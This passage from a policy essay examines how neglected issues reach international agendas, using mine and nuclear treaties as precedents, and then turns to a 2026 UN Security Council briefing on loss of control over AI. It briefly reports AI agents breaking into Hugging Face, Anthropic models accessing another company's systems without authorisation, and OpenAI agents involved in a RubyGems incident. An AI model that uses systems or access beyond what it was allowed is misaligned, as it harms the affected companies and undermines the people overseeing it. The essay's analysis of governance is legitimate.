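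Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many don't explode until somebody picks them up. Norway began its own process to negotiate a treaty in late 2006, after the weapons convention's members failed to agree on negotiations. Three years after governments signed the resulting treaty, the United States and other countries outside it tried to get a weaker agreement in Geneva that would have allowed many newer cluster munitions. About 50 governments objected, and the attempt failed. Like the EU in Antalya, they could use a consensus rule to protect a stronger text they already had.

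The nuclear ban had the widest gap between its supporters and the states that had the weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states that works by consensus, has not produced a treaty since it negotiated the 1996 nuclear test ban. Austria, Mexico and others took the issue to the General Assembly, which voted in December 2016 to hold negotiations. Negotiators finished the treaty within seven months. It has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up a warhead because of it. Supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time, as happened with mines, but nuclear-armed governments have so far shown little sign of this.

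The three treaties differ mostly in how much their members could do alone. Many of the countries with mined farmland joined the mine ban, so clearing their fields saved their own people. The nuclear ban's members have no nuclear weapons, so they cannot reduce the number of weapons by themselves.

### Issues that campaigners turn away

In each of these cases, a network of campaigning organizations had brought a demand to governments. *"Lost" Causes* (2014), by the American political scientist Charli Carpenter, examines why such networks adopt some causes and ignore others. It draws on discussions with more than 40 people who work on human security and case studies of campaigners trying to interest the big organizations in a new issue.

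Carpenter found that a few organizations at the centre of each network strongly influence which issues the rest take up, a process she called "agenda vetting". In the weapons field, these organizations include Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. If one of them adopts an issue, smaller groups, donors and sympathetic governments tend to follow, but if it declines, the issue may never reach a diplomat.

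Severity only partly explains which problems staff choose to take up. They consider whether there are victims the public will sympathize with, whether someone is clearly responsible, and whether a solution exists. They also consider who is proposing the issue, which other organizations already work on it, and whether it would interfere with existing campaigns. One cause Carpenter followed was compensation for civilians harmed by lawful attacks. Specialists in the laws of war were wary of it because paying for such harm might make it seem acceptable.

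The main disarmament organizations nearly passed over autonomous weapons as an issue. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, began warning about the weapons publicly in 2007, but for several years these organizations showed little interest, partly because the weapons had no victims yet and sounded like science fiction. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. A coalition of organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the following April, and by November 2013 governments in Geneva had agreed to discuss the subject. Their quick agreement suggests that states had not been the main obstacle before 2012.

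Bachrach and Baratz's account of city government largely leaves out this filter, because the campaigners who exclude an issue are on the same side as the people who raise it. Campaigners often have good reasons for turning an issue away. An organization with three weapons specialists cannot run ten campaigns, and if it exaggerates a remote danger, it may lose the credibility it needs for the next real one. Carpenter's findings also complicate the first test for suppression, which is whether anyone raised the issue. An investigator who looks only at what governments heard will miss demands that campaigners had already turned away.

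Loss of control over AI reached governments differently, because scientists and company executives took it almost directly to ministers. It was on the programme at the Bletchley summit before the established human rights organizations had adopted it, and Amnesty International signed a letter to Rishi Sunak complaining about the summit's focus on remote risks. The issue got on to an agenda quickly this way, but it had few of the allies who kept mines or autonomous weapons on the agenda when a host lost interest. That may help explain why so few governments seem to have protested when later summits dropped it.

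### What carries over to AI

In the disputes over fossil fuels and plastics, large groups of countries have asked for specific sentences and a smaller group has blocked them. AI negotiators have rarely reached the point of disputing specific text on loss of control. None of the published drafts of the UN's resolution on AI had a passage on it, so no state had to block one. In that respect, loss of control is closer to where autonomous weapons were before 2012 than to where fossil fuels are now. Replacing consensus with majority voting would do little to advance the issue, since most governments at the UN have put development first. The General Assembly could already vote to open negotiations on frontier AI, as it did on nuclear weapons, but no majority is asking for them.

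The lack of victims makes an agreement on catastrophic AI risk harder to reach. Survivors who had lost limbs to mines attended the negotiations in the 1990s and spoke to delegates, but nobody can testify in that way about an AI catastrophe that has not happened. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave governments a concrete event, but it injured no one. Governments can still agree to prevent future harm. In 1995 the members of the weapons convention agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army was known to have used them widely. But few armies thought they needed such lasers, whereas governments expect frontier AI to bring them wealth and military power. That expectation is probably a bigger obstacle than the lack of victims.

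A prohibition is also harder to define for AI than for mines, which inspectors can count. Loss of control is an accident, and states would have to regulate the training, testing and release of models to make it less likely. Companies need most of those same activities to make useful products. Campaigners against mines had a single demand, a ban, while people worried about AI disagree about which models to restrict and how.

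The cases differ most in how much willing states could achieve without the others. A country that clears its mines is safer whatever Russia does. Cutting carbon emissions or plastic does some good even if other countries do nothing, though production may move to them. A group of countries that agreed to strict tests for frontier models would still face danger from any model trained outside the group, most likely in the United States or China. The nuclear ban is therefore the closest of these precedents, and it is the least encouraging of the three.

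The comparison with the nuclear ban is inexact because AI developers depend on other countries in ways that nuclear-armed states mostly do not. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Companies in Taiwan make most of those chips, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory used with them. Developers also want customers in Europe, India and Brazil, whose governments can set conditions for selling there. Countries that host no frontier developer could therefore put some economic pressure on those that do, which supporters of the nuclear ban could never do to nuclear-armed states. The supplier countries could apply the most pressure, but they may also be the least free to do so, because South Korea and the Netherlands are American allies, and Taiwan relies on American support for its defence and has no seat at the UN.

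## How an excluded issue gets onto an agenda

An issue that forums have long excluded usually gets onto an agenda by one or more of four routes: a shocking event, the presiding officer's discretion, a new description that fits the forum's mandate, or support from unexpected people. Autonomous weapons reached the Geneva agenda within a year of one prominent report, after campaigners had ignored them for several years. Loss of control over AI similarly reached the UN Security Council's agenda in September 2026.

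### Kingdon's policy windows

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, wanted to know why governments suddenly take up subjects they have ignored for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he held 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that three processes run largely independently. People come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a worsening statistic. Specialists develop proposals, many of which go unused for years before anyone in power wants them. Politics changes through elections, shifts in public mood or pressure from organized groups.

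A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics shifts. Somebody with a proposal ready can then attach it to the problem while officials are paying attention. Windows close quickly, sometimes because officials feel a hearing has dealt with the matter or because nobody has a workable proposal.

The Chernobyl disaster shows how a ready proposal can speed up agreement after a crisis. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted a treaty that obliges states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. They moved this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject the year before.

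Kingdon's theory explains events better than it predicts them, since an analyst can find a problem, a proposal and a political change behind almost any decision. It is still useful alongside the work of Bachrach and Baratz, who explained how a subject stays off an agenda but said less about how it gets on.

### How each route works

In the apartment block, a fire across the street might help the electrician more than years of letters. It would be evidence that old wiring is dangerous, and no board member would want to be remembered for refusing to discuss the wiring. But a shock gets an issue onto the agenda only if people hear about it and agree on the cause. In May 2026 there was an incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed its agents were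 involved, but no government called a Security Council meeting about the incident.

A presiding officer can put a subject on the agenda without first winning a majority. If the board's chair rotated every month, the electrician would need only one sympathetic neighbour to take a turn as chair.

Describing an issue in a new way can help get it onto a forum's agenda when the forum's mandate doesn't obviously cover it. Kingdon noticed that supporters of public transport had presented the same subsidies as a solution to traffic, then pollution, then dependence on oil. The description also limits what the forum does next. In January 2000 the United States used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a debate on HIV/AIDS in Africa as a security issue. The resolution that followed in July dealt mainly with infection among peacekeepers, a small part of the epidemic.

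Unexpected supporters matter because opponents find them hard to dismiss. In January 2007, Henry Kissinger and three other veterans of American Cold War policy called for a world without nuclear weapons. Activists had made the same call for decades, but opponents could not easily call these four naive about deterrence. Barack Obama adopted the goal two years later, although no nuclear-armed state has since given up its weapons.

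The heads of AI companies have had a similar effect. Newsday (2026) reported that Sam Altman told G7 leaders in June 2026, before that summer's best-known incident, that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails for AI. Governments cannot easily call a request for oversight hostile to the industry when it comes from OpenAI. But they can suspect a sales pitch, and Yoshua Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many people do.

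### What a Council president may schedule

The presidency of the Security Council passes to a different member each month, in English alphabetical order. The president calls meetings, approves the provisional agenda and chairs the discussion. Most presidents hold at least one "signature event" on a subject of their choice.

A Security Council president who wants to discuss AI can do so under an existing agenda item. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that South Korea held its September 2025 debate under "Maintenance of international peace and security", a title that could cover almost anything. Six days before the debate, the Korean ambassador circulated a concept paper describing what members should discuss.

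At the start of that meeting, the president proposed inviting outside participants, heard no objection and declared the matter decided, according to a UN transcript. In most of the forums discussed so far, a subject stays off the agenda if nobody speaks up, but here a member that wants to keep it off has to object in public and then win a procedural vote in which no state has a veto.

Members can also test a subject beforehand in an Arria-formula meeting, an informal session outside the Council's official programme. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists two on AI. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one on disinformation and hate speech in December 2023. France, Greece and South Korea held the other, on trustworthy AI, in April 2025, 17 months before France used its presidency to call a formal meeting on the subject.

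### The meeting of 23 September 2026

Security Council Report, which monitors the Council's work, described the French meeting as the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Those risks included loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting and later explained the reasons for it in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). As evidence that AI can act outside the limits its developers set, he wrote that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 and that Anthropic's models had accessed another company's systems without authorization. France judged the risk serious enough for the Council, and Barrot thought it would be naive to assume that governments had heard about every incident.

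France's other argument, about the spread of dangerous knowledge, gave France a reason to hold the meeting in the Council. The incidents made the meeting urgent and made loss of control one of its subjects.

Britain, the United States and South Korea had each used a Security Council presidency to discuss AI without a comparable incident, and their meetings covered AI in general. The French meeting was narrower, probably because of the incidents. The statement from the Paris summit, which France hosted in February 2025, omitted loss of control. Nineteen months later, under the same president, France convened the Security Council on the subject. The forum was different, and an economic summit invites other themes, but France's change of focus would also be hard to explain without the events of that summer.

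The four people who briefed the Council were Bengio, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives their main proposals.

| Speaker | Main danger described | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control | A common definition of AI incidents; shared reporting; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
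| Altman | Building systems without strong evidence that people can keep them safe | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks; rapid incident reports; secure channels for sharing threats |
| Amodei | Misuse, such as biological weapons, and loss of control | Narrow agreements every country can support; verification; common tests; notification of serious incidents |
| Delangue | Unequal access to powerful AI | Disclosure of incidents, including full records of what agents did; more open-source AI |

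All four wanted some form of incident reporting, though they disagreed about the danger. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Delangue, whose company had suffered the break-in, warned against narratives based on fear and science-fiction imagery. Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice, saying they could slow down if they wanted to.

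Governments mostly disagreed about remedies. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report. He accepted dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador put human control of AI first among the ways to reduce risk, but said each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and by consensus, which would preserve Russia's ability to block its conclusions. The British foreign secretary called for more transparency from AI companies and better protection against accidents.

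China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke about risks that arise within AI systems and risks from their use. According to a fuller Xinhua account, he asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with both. The first category could include loss of control, although he did not name it. He also objected to exclusive technology blocs, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and promoted China's new World AI Cooperation Organization.

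Denmark and Greece, both elected members, had already supported a joint statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025. Slovenia initiated the statement as its own term ended, and France also backed it. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes the statement as recognizing both AI's potential and significant risks from irresponsible use. Elected members have no veto, but they hold ten of the Council's 15 votes and most of its presidencies, so they can bring the subject back more often than the permanent members can.

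### What the meeting produced

Xinhua's reports describe speeches and proposals but no resolution or agreed statement. The Council had met for a briefing, which does not have to produce either. That makes a briefing easy to hold and is probably why states that disagreed so much took part.

Agreeing on a text takes much more effort. Earlier the same month, the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Talks over which groups to name and over wording on new technology were reportedly tense (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). All Council members condemn terrorism, at least in principle, but they disagree about whether any international body should govern AI.

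Climate change shows how long the UN Security Council can debate an issue without reaching a decision. Britain used its presidency to hold the Council's first debate on the subject in April 2007, and other countries held more during theirs. When supporters put a resolution linking climate change with security to a vote in December 2021, 12 of the 15 members voted for it and Russia vetoed it.

Barrot called the September meeting the first stage of a long but irreversible regulatory effort. That seems optimistic, since no later Council president has to continue what France started. The Council returned to technology on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts. At that debate, António Guterres asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).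 But the theme had widened again, and the risks he singled out included battlefield targeting and the spread of falsehoods.

Fu used the November debate to warn against "overstretching the concept of national security", as reported in Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He also complained about technological barriers, so he was probably thinking of American export controls. His warning still points to a weakness of the French approach. If governments treat frontier AI as a security matter, some will find it easier to justify keeping the technology from others, and countries that want access will have a reason to oppose treating it that way.

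### 128 speeches about AI

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Debate, the annual round of speeches by national leaders at the UN. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. The Center on International Cooperation, which reports the UN's count, quotes the UN as saying that questions of "control, accountability and equitable access" were prominent.

Most of the rise is probably due to the spread of chatbots. The debate four years earlier took place in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots since. The 128 would include a president who promised AI tutors for village schools as well as one who feared that AI might escape human control.

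No comparable count exists for loss of control. The nearest measure is the number of countries that adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted it on 21 September. This measure is inexact because a country might support human control with weapons or welfare decisions in mind, and others may have shared the concern without joining.

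| What governments did that week | How many | What it tells us |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned AI in the General Debate | 128 of 194 statements | AI is a normal subject for national leaders |
| Adopted the declaration on human control | 22 countries | About a ninth of UN members took a joint position on control |
| Agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents | 2 countries, the US and China | The two leading AI powers accepted a practical arrangement, but with no public definition of an incident |

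In his speech, Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Counting speeches would therefore have classed the United States as an opponent of cooperation in the same week it agreed to the incident channel. Many countries mentioned AI in speeches that led to no new obligation.

In his last General Debate as secretary-general, Guterres said that AI was "racing ahead of our ability to understand its full consequences". According to *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026), he saw the main danger more in the lack of accountability and oversight than in the technology itself. Days earlier he had named three existential threats: runaway AI, the climate crisis and inequality. His successor takes office in January 2027 and may name different threats.

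### The campaign for red lines

In this debate, a red line is something AI systems must never do or be used for. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the Scientific Panel, presented the idea in an opening address at that year's General Assembly, according to *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* in Communications of the ACM.

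The campaign had a proposal ready before the crisis, as Kingdon advises. Having a proposal ready would also give governments a specific sentence on loss of control to accept or reject. A government can endorse "AI should be safe" without committing to anything, but if asked to ban the release of systems that can copy themselves without permission, it would have to agree or explain its refusal.

When the window opened in September 2026, however, the Council's briefers talked mostly about reporting and testing. Amodei came closest to proposing a red line when he suggested prohibiting the use of AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids states to develop those weapons by any means, so a new agreement would add little unless it placed duties on AI developers. By early December, with less than a month left in the campaign's timetable, governments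 had not agreed on any set of red lines.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told a meeting during the 2025 Assembly that there was "a very strong consensus" behind the call. That may be true of the scientists and organizations that support it. Diplomats would still have to settle how inspectors could tell that a system had crossed a line or, preferably, was about to. A line on biological weapons would be easier to agree on than one on loss of control, because almost every government already opposes the weapons and nobody has to predict how an AI system will behave.

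### Rules that would make an issue harder to bury

A window for adding an issue to the agenda depends on luck and timing. Reformers prefer rules that keep an issue on the agenda after interest fades, but the states that benefit from the present rules can often block new ones.

| Proposal | Who could block it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panels choose their own subjects | A General Assembly majority when it renews a mandate; donors who stop paying | Governments may ignore findings they did not request |
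| Incident reports trigger a meeting | The US and China; companies that hold the evidence | Exposure of security weaknesses; meetings about trivial events |
| Forums publish their drafts | The host, or delegations that insist on private talks | More posturing and harder compromises |
| Standing agenda items | Any seven Security Council members; a majority in the Assembly | Staff time, and a risk of empty routine |
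| A vote when consensus fails | Any state, if changing the rule needs consensus | The losing states may leave |

The Scientific Panel can already choose any non-military subject, as it did for its brief on AI agents, but no forum has to respond to what it writes. The Dialogue's co-chairs could address this by giving each new brief a session, which would take a few hours and need no vote. Making the practice permanent would require the Assembly's agreement. Extending the Panel's freedom to military AI would be much harder, since it would reopen the compromise that created the Panel.

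All four briefers in September supported incident reporting, but none of their proposals would oblige governments to meet after a report. The International Health Regulations, which governments revised after the SARS epidemic of 2003, offer a model. Under them, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The organization's director-general can then call an expert committee even if the country objects. No body has that authority over AI, and the United States would almost certainly refuse to grant it.

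A weaker version needs no treaty, because the Security Council's president must call a meeting if any member asks for one. A single elected member could publish a threshold and promise to request a meeting whenever an AI incident exceeds it. Other members might vote the item down, but they would have to do so openly. The danger is that a company has a reason to classify a serious incident as minor if the incident might send its chief executive to the Council. Aviation authorities deal with a similar problem by keeping many reports of near misses confidential, and a reporting system for AI incidents could likewise separate technical reports from the political trigger.

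Publishing drafts would mostly help outsiders see what happened. Readers of the UN's 2025 drafts could tell that the Panel's duty to give early warnings had been removed, but not who wanted it removed. A host could also record which government asked for each change. The political scientist David Stasavage argued in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004) that negotiators who know the public is watching tend to posture, because they want to look loyal to the people they represent. Releasing the drafts some months after a summit would reduce posturing while still discouraging quiet deletions. It would not help with passages that officials were afraid to write in the first place.

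Once a subject is a standing item, the burden is on whoever wants to stop discussing it. The Security Council keeps a list of the matters before it, and an item normally stays there until three years have passed without a meeting on it. Council presidents have discussed AI under the general item on peace and security, so AI has no item of its own. Nine members could create one, and no state could veto it. Russia has long opposed treating AI as a separate subject, and some developing countries might join Russia in opposing a new item if they expected it to lead to export controls.

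Standing items have also worked badly in some forums. The UN Human Rights Council has discussed Israel and the Palestinian territories under a standing item since 2007, and the United States cited that item among its reasons for leaving the body in 2018. For most governments, the usual drawback of a standing item on AI risk would be the time it takes from their few AI specialists.

If forums that work by consensus switched to voting, no single state could veto a decision, but this would do little to advance the issue of loss of control over AI while most governments put development first. A narrower reform would let a majority decide what to discuss but still require consensus to adopt anything. Worried governments could then get the issue discussed, and powerful states would have less reason to walk out because they could still block adoption. States that rely on keeping a subject off the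 agenda would lose the most from this reform, and any one of them could block it because the reform itself would need consensus.

The most realistic of these measures are those a single actor can take without anyone's permission. Switzerland could publish the drafts of its 2027 summit declaration, and one Council member could announce a threshold for requesting meetings. Both measures would lapse when the host or the member changed, because no negotiated agreement would bind their successors.

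### Plans for New York in May 2027

The next scheduled opportunity is the second Global Dialogue. According to the United Nations, the Panel's next annual report is due to inform the discussion. The meeting will run back to back with a UN forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals. This saves delegations travel, but many will arrive with development specialists and instructions focused on development.

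*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, January 2026) proposes that the first two Dialogues produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap with six annexes, in three stages over 24 months. Consultations would first settle the structure. Expert sessions would then supply the content for an interim report by the chairs. Finally, a "zero draft" would go through regional consultations before reaching the General Assembly. The first annex would set out common tests for frontier models, shared categories of risk and thresholds for disclosure. The third would widen access to computing power, data and skills.

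Putting both annexes into one document gives governments with different priorities something to trade. It also means everyone would notice if the first annex disappeared from a list of six. But the plan requires a great deal of the Dialogue, which Camelli and de Mooij themselves describe as a "non-negotiating format". The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so even the small secretariat they recommend would depend on voluntary contributions.

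The United States could also withhold its support. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* says that US opposition to multilateral AI governance cast doubt on whether the process would mean much. The co-chairs choose the topics, so the United States cannot veto a session on loss of control. But it could refuse to join the "common understandings" the co-chairs are supposed to seek through consultations, and they may drop a subject in advance to avoid such a refusal.

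Incident reporting is the most likely way to keep loss of control on the agenda through those consultations. China asked for emergency response and cross-border cooperation in September, Britain wanted protection against accidents, and the United States has accepted a channel with China. Delegates could propose common definitions and incident notification under the Dialogue's existing topic of safety, without using phrases Washington dislikes. As with HIV/AIDS in 2000, supporters would get only the part of the problem that fits the forum onto its agenda. Governments would learn about systems that had already escaped, but they would not have settled whether companies should build systems that nobody could bring back under control.
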